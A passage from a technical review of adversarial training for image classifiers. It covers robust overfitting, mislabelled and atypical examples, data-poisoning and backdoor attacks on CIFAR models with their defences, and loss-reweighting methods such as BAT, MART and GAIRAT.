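Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Liu and colleagues. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed pictures according to their current loss under attack. Robust overfitting remained when they removed high-loss pictures at epoch 100, but disappeared when they ignored low-loss pictures from the start of training. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, attacks on some pictures become too weak for it to learn from, and that continuing to train on these pictures does harm.

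The contradiction arises partly because the two groups classify pictures differently. Liu and colleagues call a picture hard if its *average* loss over training is high, whereas Yu and colleagues classify it by its current loss. A hard picture therefore becomes a low-loss picture as soon as the network fits it. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from pictures whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell at epoch 100, not from those already fitted. The pictures fitted late must include many of the hard ones that Liu and colleagues blame.

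Ignoring every picture whose loss is below a threshold also stops the network from fitting hard pictures closely, because training skips them too once their loss drops that low. Under both accounts, this should therefore reduce robust overfitting.

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, made a similar distinction in standard training. Soon after the first learning-rate cut, the share of CIFAR-10 training images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20 percentage points. Test error was 4.84% with all the training images, 4.42% without those on which the network had just become confident, and 5.57% without those on which it was already confident. The network's loss on the first group barely rose after those images were removed, so it had memorised them durably.

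Lin and colleagues call this over-memorisation. In adversarial training, they found a similar jump in the network's confidence on both attacked and unaltered pictures when robust overfitting began. They apply the same explanation to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a fast one-step attack suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks. The work also forms a chapter of Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*.

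### The small-loss results under AutoAttack

Much of the evidence that small-loss examples contribute to robust overfitting weakens under a stronger attack. Yu and colleagues tried two ways of keeping losses from becoming small. One scales any loss below 1.5 up to 1.5. The other temporarily shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the small losses, then computes the update from there. Lin and colleagues instead skipped every image whose loss without an attack was below 1.5. All the results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

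| Study | Training method | PGD: best / last | AutoAttack: best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Ordinary | 52.29% / 44.43% | 47.99% / 42.08% |
| Yu and colleagues | Small losses multiplied | 56.90% / 56.87% | 28.12% / 26.93% |
| Yu and colleagues | Weights shifted | 58.48% / 57.65% | 50.70% / 50.32% |
| Lin and colleagues | Ordinary | 52.33% / 45.16% | 48.02% / 42.70% |
| Lin and colleagues | Small-loss pictures skipped | 55.48% / 52.52% | 42.87% / 32.90% |

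Skipping small-loss images during training appears to prevent robust overfitting when robustness is measured with PGD, but under AutoAttack it increases the late drop in robust accuracy from about 5 points to 10. Lin and colleagues suggest that the skipped images contained useful information. The threshold makes this likely. At a loss of 1.5, the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%, so many of the skipped images can hardly count as memorised.

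The best evidence for this account is that shifting the weights does work under AutoAttack. But the method makes the model fit the whole training set less closely. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), more than 40% of training images have a loss below 0.5 late in ordinary adversarial training, compared with about 20% under this method. The gain could come from a looser fit to hard images, easy images, or both.

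### Where the predictions differ

| Change to training | Hard examples | Mismatched labels | Shared features | Small losses | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hard examples | Less overfitting | Less | Unclear | Little change | Less, if the cut is large enough |
| Randomise the hardest pictures' labels | Little change | More | Unclear | Little change | Little change |
| Soften labels | Less | Less | Less | Less | Usually less |
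| Shrink the budget | Less | Less | Less | More, unless the threshold also changes | Less |

The clearest conflict is in the first row, where Yu and colleagues still saw robust overfitting after removing high-loss images. They may have removed too few. Dong, Liu and Shang had earlier found that the overfitting disappeared only after they removed a large share of CIFAR-10, and a smaller cut leaves many fairly hard images for the network to fit later. Robust overfitting disappeared after some of the removals, and it did not occur when Liu and colleagues trained on only the 10,000 easiest images. Both results count against the claim that easy images cause the problem by themselves.

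The mismatch account does not easily explain why randomising labels made almost no difference to the curve of robust accuracy. If incorrect labels cause robust overfitting, replacing thousands of mostly correct labels with random ones should make it much worse. The account is consistent with this result only if an attack already makes the hardest pictures' labels nearly meaningless to the network, and it then becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that the network memorises pictures it can't learn.

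Every account can explain why soft labels reduce robust overfitting, so their success does not favour any one of them. But soft labels do not prevent robust overfitting when the teacher is confident about pictures the student can't learn, and the damage grows with the share of such pictures in the training set. This supports the hard-example account. To explain the same result, Wei and colleagues would need to show that confident teachers also fail to preserve shared features.

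The small-loss account has difficulty explaining results at small perturbation budgets. Yu and colleagues themselves found that when the attack is weak, nearly all training images have small losses, yet robust overfitting doesn't occur. They answer that whether a loss is too small depends on the strength of the attack, so the threshold has to change with the budget.

Results at very large budgets give little support to the explanation based on shared features. Liu and colleagues report worse overfitting as the budget grows, but Wei and colleagues found that the late fall in robust accuracy shrank from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. They argue that networks trained against such strong attacks learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to lose. However, these networks also have less robust accuracy to lose. As a share of the best robust accuracy, the fall is 11%,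 12% and 10%, with no clear trend.

### The same pictures without the late fall

Hard examples may be necessary for robust overfitting without being sufficient. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, a form of adversarial training that gives the attacker and the network different objectives instead of a shared loss. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached about the same best robust accuracy as with ordinary adversarial training and kept it to the end of training. The images and labels were unchanged, so the drop in robust accuracy late in ordinary adversarial training must also depend on how the attack chooses its perturbations.

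*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that replacing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, with a newer one called Muon made networks robust much sooner but did not prevent robust overfitting. The paper suggests that the falling learning rate and the limited training data also contribute.

BETA seriously challenges any account that blames robust overfitting on particular training images alone, but it could work by leaving the hard images unfitted. Comparing the training loss of BETA and ordinary networks on the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 would settle whether it does. If both fit those images equally closely, fitting them can't be enough to cause the late fall in robust accuracy.

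## Random errors, human errors and deliberate poisoning compared

Most theorems linking wrong labels to adversarial vulnerability assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. But people mostly mislabel pictures that confuse them, and an attacker puts errors wherever they do the most damage. Two training sets with the same share of wrong labels can therefore produce networks with very different robustness.

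### Random flips and a worst-case poisoner

Paleka and Sanyal compare two ways for wrong labels to enter a training set. In one, random noise flips each of $T$ labels with probability $\eta$. In the other, a poisoner places $N = \eta m$ wrongly labelled examples anywhere that real inputs can occur, and the rest of a set of $m$ examples is correct. Write $R_\rho$ for the share of inputs that lie within a budget $\rho$ of a wrongly labelled example. Their Theorem 5 shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

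$$R^{\text{random}}_{2\rho} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,R^{\text{poison}}_{\rho} \qquad\text{if}\qquad T \;\ge\; \frac{2N}{\eta\,R^{\text{poison}}_{\rho}}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

Random noise therefore does at least half the damage of the best poisoner, provided that the later attack on the network has twice the budget and the training set is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $N$. The proof follows that of their general noise theorem, but uses the balls of radius $\rho$ around the poisoner's examples. The factor of one half again comes from discarding balls that contain too little data. The attacker needs twice the budget because a random mislabelled example can land anywhere in a ball, up to $2\rho$ from another input there.

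Random noise is nearly as harmful as poisoning at the same noise rate, but the theorem can require much more data. Suppose that a poisoner exposes half of all inputs by mislabelling 500 of 50,000 examples. At the same 1% noise rate and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.84 million examples with random label noise to guarantee that a quarter of inputs are exposed at twice the perturbation budget. About 18,400 of those examples are mislabelled, 37 times as many as in the poisoned set.

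The theorem also covers only errors on inputs close to a mislabelled example, and in high dimensions even a skilled poisoner may find few such inputs. It doesn't cover errors that a mislabelled example causes on inputs far from it, or poisoning that alters the images themselves.

### Errors confined to rare pictures

Some patterns of errors are less harmful than random noise. Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 6 describes data on a number line, in $A$ common intervals and $B$ rare ones, where $B$ is much larger than $A$. Each group of intervals contains half of the data, and every correct label is the same. In one training set, labels are wrong at rate $\eta$ in all the intervals. In the other, they are wrong only in the rare intervals, at rate $2\eta$, so the expected number of errors is the same.

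In one hypothetical case, there are 10 common intervals and 100,000 rare ones, each half a unit long. The training set has 10,000 examples and a noise rate of 1%, and the attacker can move an input by 0.1.

- With errors everywhere, each common interval contains about five wrong labels. Between them they expose about 80% of the interval, so every classifier that fits the labels has an adversarial risk of about 0.4 or more.
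- With errors only in rare intervals, about 100 wrong labels are scattered over 100,000 intervals. A classifier that is wrong only at those points has an adversarial risk of at most about 0.0002.

An error in a rare interval exposes only the few inputs that fall there. This protection weakens as the dataset grows, because the rare intervals eventually fill with wrong labels too. It also depends on the classifier. The proposition shows that a robust classifier can fit the rare errors, but a neural network may fit them in a way that affects inputs elsewhere.

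### Labels from human annotators

Human labelling errors might follow the harmless pattern, since rare and confusing pictures are the hardest to label. To test this, Paleka and Sanyal used a second set of labels that human annotators had given to the CIFAR training pictures. About 9% of these labels are wrong on CIFAR-10, where each label is the majority vote of three annotators, and about 40% are wrong on CIFAR-100. The researchers trained ResNet34 networks until the networks fitted every label, and did the same with the original labels and with random errors at the same rates.

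Random errors reduced accuracy under PGD more than human errors did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. These networks had only standard training, which leaves almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so differences in their robustness can be measured only at much smaller perturbation budgets.

The pictures that people mislabelled in CIFAR-10 also had higher average memorisation scores than their classes as a whole. This fits Feldman's suggestion that mislabelled pictures are mostly atypical, but only if the scores were computed with the original labels. With the wrong labels, almost any picture would have a high score, because a model trained on the other pictures would be unlikely to predict the wrong label.

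Human errors also differ from random ones in the wrong labels people choose. A person may call a cat a dog, but hardly ever a truck. The experiment doesn't show whether human errors do less harm because of these labels or because of which pictures people mislabel. The label-shuffling test in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which used adversarial training, suggests that the choice of picture matters. Its wrong labels were equally arbitrary on learnable and unlearnable pictures, but did far more harm on the learnable ones.

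### Wrong labels on pictures that already do harm

Paleka and Sanyal kept the atypical pictures and changed their labels, whereas Xu and colleagues left the pictures out. This difference explains why labelling errors on atypical pictures do so little harm even though correctly labelled ones can make an adversarially trained network worse.

When Lee and colleagues made both comparisons with the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures, most of the harm to robustness came from fitting the pictures, whether or not their labels were correct. Mislabelling these pictures therefore reduces robustness only a little further, although it still lowers clean accuracy. Mislabelling an ordinary picture of an apple is different, because that picture would have been useful with its correct label.

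The training method may matter as well. Human errors might do more harm in adversarial training, where a network can't rely on faint details to fit an odd picture. Repeating the human-label test with adversarial training would show whether they do.

### Kinds of data poisoning

A poisoner can change labels, pictures or both. Label flipping changes only the labels, and so produces ordinary mislabelled examples in places that the attacker chooses. A clean-label attack alters the pictures slightly and leaves the labels correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. Attacks also differ in their aim:

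- An availability attack lowers accuracy on test pictures in general.
- A targeted attack makes the network give one particular test picture a label that the attacker has chosen. The test picture itself stays unaltered.
- A backdoor attack makes the network misclassify any picture that contains a trigger, such as a small patch.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) classes targeted and backdoor attacks as attacks on a model's integrity. An availability attack makes accuracy poor, so a developer can notice it before releasing the model, but an integrity attack may leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which compares label flipping with backdoors at several poisoning rates, therefore measures how often a backdoor's trigger works as well as clean accuracy.

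### Correct labels that mislead a network

An attack that changes no labels provides the closest link between poisoning and mislabelling. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every CIFAR-10 training picture so that a trained network misclassified it. They kept the correct labels and used standard training to fit new networks to the altered pictures. The table gives clean accuracy for a ResNet-18.

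| Training pictures | Labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 94.56% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | Correct | 90.52% |
| Attacked, up to 4/255 | Correct | 40.14% |
| Attacked, up to 8/255 | Correct | 6.25% |
| Attacked, up to 8/255 | The first network's wrong answers | 75.69% |

An accuracy of 6.25% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network has learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues liken this to training on mislabelled data. An attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat adds cat features too faint for a person to notice. The label is still "dog", so a network trained on such pictures learns to associate those features with dogs, and then classifies real cats as dogs. When the researchers altered the images in each class towards one particular other class, networks trained on them confused exactly those pairs.

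The last row of the table supports this explanation. Labels that look wrong to a person restore most of the accuracy because they match the features the network uses. Accuracy is still 19 points short, so the poisoning only partly resembles mislabelling. Fowl and colleagues also labelled SVHN house numbers with the first network's CIFAR-10 predictions, and a network trained on them learned much less about CIFAR-10. The attacked pictures must therefore contain real features of the other classes.

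Adversarial training also uses attacked pictures with their original labels, but it produces a working classifier because it attacks each picture afresh as the network changes. Fowl and colleagues altered each picture only once, so the network could rely on the alteration as a clue throughout training. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy on the altered training pictures but only 6.16% on the original versions.

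The attack depends on altering nearly all the training pictures. If 10% of them are clean, a network trained on the mixture reaches 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% for one trained on the clean pictures alone. With 80% clean, the figures are 93.65% and 93.90% respectively. In a mixed dataset, the poisoned pictures are mostly useless rather than harmful. By contrast, even a small share of accidental wrong labels can reduce robustness.

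### Adversarial training as a defence

If the altered pictures stay close to the originals, a network that gives the right label throughout the neighbourhood of each altered picture must also be right about the original. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned this into a theorem. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the original data and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ the poisoned data, with every input altered by at most $\epsilon$ and every label unchanged. For any classifier $f$,

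$$R_{\text{clean}}(f,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the expected loss without an attack and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the expected worst-case loss at budget $\epsilon$. Adversarial training on poisoned data therefore lowers an upper limit on the clean loss.

The guarantee requires the trainer's budget to be at least as large as the poisoner's, and it can be weak. If the classifier is wrong under attack on 40% of the poisoned data, the theorem guarantees only that it is wrong on at most 40% of clean data.

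Practical results are better than this. When Fowl and colleagues used adversarial training on their poisoned CIFAR-10, clean accuracy reached 83.01%. None of the other defences they tried, which included adding noise, blending pictures together and limiting each example's effect on training, exceeded 25%. Adversarial training on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 usually gives a clean accuracy of about 85% to 87%, so most of the remaining loss comes from adversarial training itself. That loss is much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall in a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% without any poison.

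*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that, in practice, adversarial training can weaken poisons even when its perturbation budget is smaller than the poisoner's. It also finds that the poisons lose more of their effect as the training budget grows.

### When clean accuracy survives but robustness does not

The theorem's guarantee covers only clean accuracy. The same group showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) that a poisoner can instead target the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide.

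Their model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature with average value $y$ and $d$ weak features with average value $\eta y$, all with standard deviation $\sigma$. The poisoner can move every feature by $\epsilon$. Moving features away from the correct class makes the training data misleading, as in Fowl and colleagues' attack, while moving them towards it makes the data look easier to classify than it is.

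For standard training on this kind of data, the 2021 paper proves that moving the weak features away from the correct class does more harm than moving them towards it. For adversarial training, moving them towards the correct class does more harm. If the poisoner moves the features away, training at budget $\epsilon$ still produces a robust classifier that uses only the strong feature. If the poisoner moves them towards the correct class, the weak features have average value $(\eta+\epsilon)y$ in the training data. The attack used in training reduces the size of this average by $\epsilon$, which leaves $\eta y$, the same as in standard training on the original data. The classifier therefore relies on all the weak features.

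With $\eta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\sigma = 1/3$ and 30,000 weak features, the classifier's clean accuracy is almost 100%, and so is its robust accuracy on the poisoned training data. On new, unpoisoned inputs, its robust accuracy is about 0.1%, because the attacker can shift each weak feature's average from 0.01 to −0.01. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have a robust accuracy of 99.8%.

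A larger training budget solves the problem. In this model, $\epsilon + \eta$ is just enough. For any data, $2\epsilon$ suffices to ensure that a low training loss means a low loss on the original data under attack, because the poisoner may have moved a picture by $\epsilon$ and the attacker may move it by another $\epsilon$ at test time. Tao and colleagues suggest about $1.5\epsilon$ to $1.75\epsilon$ in practice, or 12/255 to 14/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget. But a larger budget also lowers clean accuracy and makes more training pictures too hard to learn.

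### Poisons made to survive adversarial training

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) designed a poison to work against adversarial training. It adds features of another class that are strong enough to survive the attacks used in training. They altered every training picture by up to 32/255, four times the trainer's budget of 8/255, and tested a ResNet-18 with PGD at 8/255.

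On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 27.18% to 11.52%, a relative loss of 57.6%. It fell much further on CIFAR-10, from 51.71% to 0.57%, and on SVHN, from 56.88% to 0.46%. Robust accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 training set exceeded 95%, so a developer who looked only at the training data would have thought training had gone unusually well. Clean test accuracy fell from 85.14% to 56.52%, a drop that a trustworthy test set would reveal.

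The next table shows how the CIFAR-10 result depends on the trainer's budget.

| Training budget | Original data: clean / robust | Poisoned data: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% / 29.26% | 18.05% / 0% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% / 41.05% | 22.16% / 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% / 51.71% | 56.52% / 0.57% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% / 52.54% | 67.36% / 44.25% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% / 29.38% | 32.53% / 27.83% |

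When the trainer's budget is 16/255, half the poisoner's, adversarial training recovers most of the robust accuracy, although clean accuracy is far below the usual 85%. The attack is therefore consistent with the 2021 theorem, which requires the trainer's budget to match the poisoner's. It shows how badly adversarial training can fail when the trainer underestimates the size of the alteration.

The poison also works only when almost all the training pictures are poisoned. With 80% of the training set poisoned, robust accuracy was 37.92%, slightly higher than the 35.15% from training on the clean fifth alone. As with Fowl and colleagues' poison, when a modest amount of clean data is present, the poisoned pictures add little but no longer ruin the model.

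Later work calls such poisons "unlearnable examples", because they can be used to stop companies from training on pictures that people post online. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) observes that two well-known versions designed to resist adversarial training work only when the training budget is less than half the poison's, and proposes a method meant to remove that weakness. Of the methods compared on CIFAR-10, the new poison gives the lowest test accuracy under standard training and under adversarial training at 2/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and ties with the best earlier method at 4/255. Defences designed for unlearnable examples vary widely in how well they work against it, with one recovering about 70% accuracy and another only about 20%.

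Adversarial training can lower accuracy even without poisoning. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% test accuracy after adversarial training on its poisoned data, 21.5 points lower than after training on the original examples. The higher figure appears to come from standard training. If so, adversarial training itself accounts for part of the gap, and isolating the poison's effect would require a comparison with adversarial training on the original data.

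### Attacks on a single prediction

Targeted attacks need far fewer poisoned pictures. Geiping and colleagues tested a defence that adapts adversarial training to poisons. During training, it creates poisons against randomly chosen pictures and teaches the network to label both the poisons and their targets correctly. In one test, the attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures by up to 16/255, and the trainer retrained only the last layer of an existing ResNet-18. Each success rate comes from 20 attacks.

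| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
| Training against fresh poisons | 10% | 88.64% |
| Filter based on clusters of activations | 0% | 91.34% |

Training against poisons protected the network almost as well as ordinary adversarial training and reduced accuracy much less. It works by treating the poisoned pictures as if they had wrong labels. In an undefended network, the poisoned pictures cause the target picture to be misclassified into their own class. The defended network instead puts some poisoned pictures in the same class as the target, despite their recorded labels.

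The filter did even better here, but the conditions favoured it. Poisoned pictures clustered tightly around the target in the network's internal representation, and Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons. The same filter did not help against a backdoor that used a small noisy patch on 5% of the pictures. The trigger worked 79.72% of the time with the filter and 69.89% without any defence. Training with patches cut from other pictures reduced the trigger's success rate to 25.80% and kept clean accuracy above 91%. Geiping and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows what a filter measures can design poisons that look normal by that measure.

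Ordinary adversarial training does not fully protect against targeted attacks either. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, altered 4% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures by up to 16/255. A ResNet-18 trained adversarially at 2/255 then gave the target picture the attacker's label in 62.5% of trials. An older attack designed for standard training never succeeded. The poison barely changed overall clean or robust accuracy, so a validation set would not have revealed it. However, it transferred poorly, and never changed a VGG-11 network's prediction for the unattacked target picture. The limit on the poison's changes was also eight times the limit used in adversarial training.

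Robust overfitting made the attack stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained eight networks on one poisoned dataset for each of three training lengths. The attack failed on every network trained for 40 passes, before robust overfitting began. It succeeded in 62.5% of trials with 60 passes and in all trials with 80. The results come from a single target picture, but the pattern resembles the late fitting of hard and mislabelled examples and suggests that early stopping may also limit poisoning.

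### A small share of optimised examples

For years, altering a small part of the training set seemed to do little damage to a neural network's overall accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal noted in 2022 that flipping a few labels can badly damage simpler models, but that neural networks were surprisingly resistant. They cited evidence that, on some datasets, optimised poisoning lowered test accuracy about as much as random label noise did.

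*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger poisoning attack. It uses metagradients, which measure how a small change to the training data would alter the finished model's performance, to modify 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training examples (2.5%). The attack lowered clean accuracy from about 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one point under the same conditions.

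Engstrom and colleagues modified the training procedure to make metagradients more informative, which a real attacker could not do. When they used the same poisons with an ordinary training procedure, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

The poisoner in this experiment has fewer limits than the one in Fowl and colleagues' attack. The poisoned pictures only have to be valid images, so they may look nothing like the originals, and the labels can change too. Fowl and colleagues' poison, which stayed within a budget of 8/255 and kept the correct labels, lowered accuracy by less than one point when it made up a fifth of the training set. The comparison suggests that a small share of poison can seriously reduce accuracy, but perhaps only if the changes are large. Engstrom and colleagues measured clean accuracy, so the effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

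The result also shows that Theorem 5 has little bearing on poisoning in general. Random noise can do almost as much damage as a poisoner who only chooses where to put wrong labels, but a poisoner who designs the pictures to change how the network learns can do far more.

### Telling an accident from an attack

Whether an error is deliberate makes no difference to training, but it matters when choosing a defence. Accidental errors don't change when a developer adopts a new filter, but an attacker can test poisoned examples against the filter and redesign them. A method that works on accidental errors may therefore fail against an attacker who knows about it.

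Optimising a bad example increases its effect on the network. Accidental errors push a network in many directions, and correctly labelled neighbours can often outweigh them, whereas poisons push it in a coordinated direction. Wang and colleagues found that adding features of randomly chosen classes did little harm to adversarial training, but adding features of the same wrong class to every picture in a class did much more harm.

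The number of bad examples is a less reliable guide, because harmful accidental examples can outnumber the poisons in a dataset. CIFAR-10's training set probably contains about 270 accidental wrong labels, and it has about 5,200 pictures that a ResNet-18 can't learn robustly. The targeted attacks above used 500 to 2,000 poisoned pictures and the metagradient attack used 1,000, while the attacks on whole datasets altered all 50,000.

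Detection methods for wrong labels may be least useful against the largest attacks. A random wrong label on an ordinary picture stands out because the picture differs from the others in its labelled class. But when a poisoner adds the same features to every picture in a class, each picture shares those features with the rest, so it would probably have a low memorisation score and a low training loss, and look typical. Checking the labels by eye would not help, because they are correct. Testing the model on a small set of pictures from a trusted source would immediately reveal this kind of poisoning through poor accuracy, but it would not reveal a targeted attack unless the set happened to include the target.

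## Training methods that discount, soften or correct suspect examples

Leaving the hardest pictures out of adversarial training can raise robust accuracy, but it lowers clean accuracy, and nobody knows the right cut-off in advance. Other methods keep every picture but change how the network learns from it. They can give a suspect example less weight, make its label less certain, or move the label towards another class, and one method deliberately adds wrong labels.

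### Discounting harmful atypical examples

Xu and colleagues designed Benign Adversarial Training (BAT) to stop a network from learning that apple-like things are plates, while still letting it learn from other unusual pictures. BAT gives each attacked training picture $x'$ a "poisoning score", the highest probability that the network assigns to any wrong class:

$$q(x') = \max_{t \neq y} F_t(x').$$

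The picture's loss then gets the weight

$$w = e^{-\alpha q(x')}$$

if the picture has a high memorisation score and the network currently misclassifies it under attack. Every other picture has a weight of 1.

With a poisoning score of 0.8, the weight is 0.45 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.20 at $\alpha = 2$. Even at a score of 1 the weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so every example still has some influence. Before weighting, the picture's pull on the network's output for the recorded class is one minus the probability of that class, so it is at least 0.8 here. Weighting at $\alpha = 1$ reduces a pull of 0.8 to 0.36, the same as for an ordinary picture that the network gets right with 64% confidence. The discount also ends as soon as the network classifies the attacked picture correctly. BAT therefore slows the fitting of harmful examples but doesn't prevent it.

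BAT adds a second term because accuracy on typical pictures fell slightly late in training even when Xu and colleagues left out every atypical one. For two typical pictures $i$ and $j$ of the same class, and $K$ typical pictures of other classes, this term is the average of

$$-\log \frac{e^{h_i \cdot h_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{h_i \cdot h_k/\tau}},$$

where $h$ is the network's internal representation of an attacked picture and $\tau$ is a constant. It falls when pictures of one class have similar representations and pictures of different classes have dissimilar ones. Xu and colleagues motivate the term with their cosine measurement, which is ambiguous, but they also tested it directly. On CIFAR-100, moderate amounts of weighting and class separation improved both clean and robust accuracy, while too much of either lowered clean accuracy.

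The next table gives their CIFAR-100 results for a ResNet18, as clean accuracy / robust accuracy under PGD.

| Method | Atypical | Typical | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, most robust checkpoint | 29.5% / 7.7% | 90.6% / 59.0% | 56.9% / 27.4% |
| Plain adversarial training, most accurate checkpoint | 40.1% / 8.3% | 88.3% / 51.0% | 57.8% / 21.9% |
| TRADES | 37.3% / 10.9% | 88.9% / 57.1% | 56.6% / 26.9% |
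| MART | 25.3% / 10.1% | 85.3% / 62.2% | 51.8% / 30.4% |
| GAIRAT | 31.6% / 8.2% | 90.6% / 60.7% | 58.2% / 27.8% |
| BAT, $\alpha = 1$ | 36.3% / 8.7% | 92.3% / 58.8% | 59.5% / 27.3% |
| BAT, $\alpha = 2$ | 33.1% / 7.4% | 92.3% / 60.3% | 59.3% / 27.4% |

Early stopping protects robustness but leaves clean accuracy on atypical pictures at only 29.5%. Training longer, to the most accurate checkpoint, raises that figure by more than ten points but lowers overall robust accuracy by 5.5 points. BAT keeps most of the robustness of early stopping and most of the clean accuracy gained by training longer. Doubling $\alpha$, which strengthens BAT's discounting, lowers clean accuracy on atypical pictures from 36.3% to 33.1%. BAT does not improve robust accuracy on atypical pictures, which stays below 11% with every method.

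BAT kept its lead in clean accuracy in the other tests, but its robustness gains are harder to judge. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it scored 24.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.5% for plain adversarial training. However, the plain network's figures are the same at its most robust and most accurate checkpoints, and they nearly match those Xu and colleagues report for a fully trained network. If the plain network had already overfitted, early stopping would explain part of the difference. BAT also needs a memorisation score for every training image, and estimating these scores well requires training thousands of networks.

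### Weights that point in opposite directions

Other methods differ in whether they give hard examples less weight or more. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) estimates how far each picture is from the decision boundary and gives the closest ones the most weight, because they are the easiest to attack. Zhu and colleagues found that mislabelled pictures also tend to lie close to the boundary of their recorded class, so GAIRAT probably gives many of them extra weight.

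MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) uses the second term of the TRADES loss, which rewards predictions that stay stable under attack. It multiplies this term by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the recorded label on the clean picture. A picture whose label gets a probability of 0.1 has nine times the weight of one whose label gets 0.9. This pushes the network to keep its predictions stable on hard pictures, whether or not those predictions are correct. That may be why MART has the lowest clean accuracy on atypical pictures in the table above.

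Zhang and colleagues use memorisation weights that make an unusual picture count for more when clean and less when attacked. Their method keeps a bank of 2,048 prototype representations, updated throughout training, and measures the distance $d$ from each picture's representation to the nearest prototype. It multiplies the loss for the clean version by $e^{d/10}$ and the loss for the attacked version by $e^{-d/10}$. This weighting fits the evidence that atypical pictures mostly help clean accuracy.

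In plain adversarial training, the method also gives the clean loss a base weight of 0.2 and the attacked loss 0.8. For a picture at distance 5, the weights become 0.33 and 0.49, so the clean loss's share rises from 20% to about 40%. The prototypes are supposed to represent typical pictures, but Zhang and colleagues update them only with pictures that the network misclassifies. The weights still look sensible on the examples they show, with high weights for plain views of frogs and trucks, and low weights for oddly coloured frogs and trucks that look like toys.

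Ge and colleagues changed the weight on the stability term in TRADES for only some of the training images. Lowering it on the 30% with the least confident predictions under attack gained more clean accuracy for each point of robustness lost than lowering it on the most confident 30%. Raising it worked best on the most confident images. They recommend giving the stability term more weight on images that rank higher in confidence, which is nearly the reverse of MART.

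| Method | Signal | Treatment of an atypical picture |
|---|---|---|
| BAT | Memorisation score and confidence in a wrong class | Less weight while the network misclassifies it |
| GAIRAT | Distance to the decision boundary | More weight if it is close |
| MART | Confidence on the clean picture | More weight on stability |
| Memorisation weights | Distance to the nearest prototype | More weight when clean, less when attacked |
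| Ge and colleagues | Average confidence under attack | Less weight on stability |

Ge and colleagues also found that robust overfitting is worse with MART and GAIRAT than with TRADES. Memorisation weights nearly remove robust overfitting, at least under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training fell from 27.09% at its best checkpoint to 21.97% at the end, while that of the weighted version fell only from 30.47% to 30.09%.

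### Softening labels in proportion to difficulty

Giving an example less weight reduces its influence on the network but doesn't change the prediction it trains the network to make. Given enough training, a down-weighted picture labelled "plate" still drives the network towards complete confidence in "plate". Softening the label changes that target. If the label gives "plate" a probability of 0.6, the example raises the network's predicted probability when it is below 0.6 and lowers it when it is above.

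Lee and colleagues use this in difficulty-proportional label smoothing. They train normally for 90 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each clean picture. They then rescale these counts into a difficulty $s_i$ that runs from 0 for the easiest picture to 1 for the hardest. For the rest of training, the recorded class of picture $i$ has the probability

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)s_i,$$

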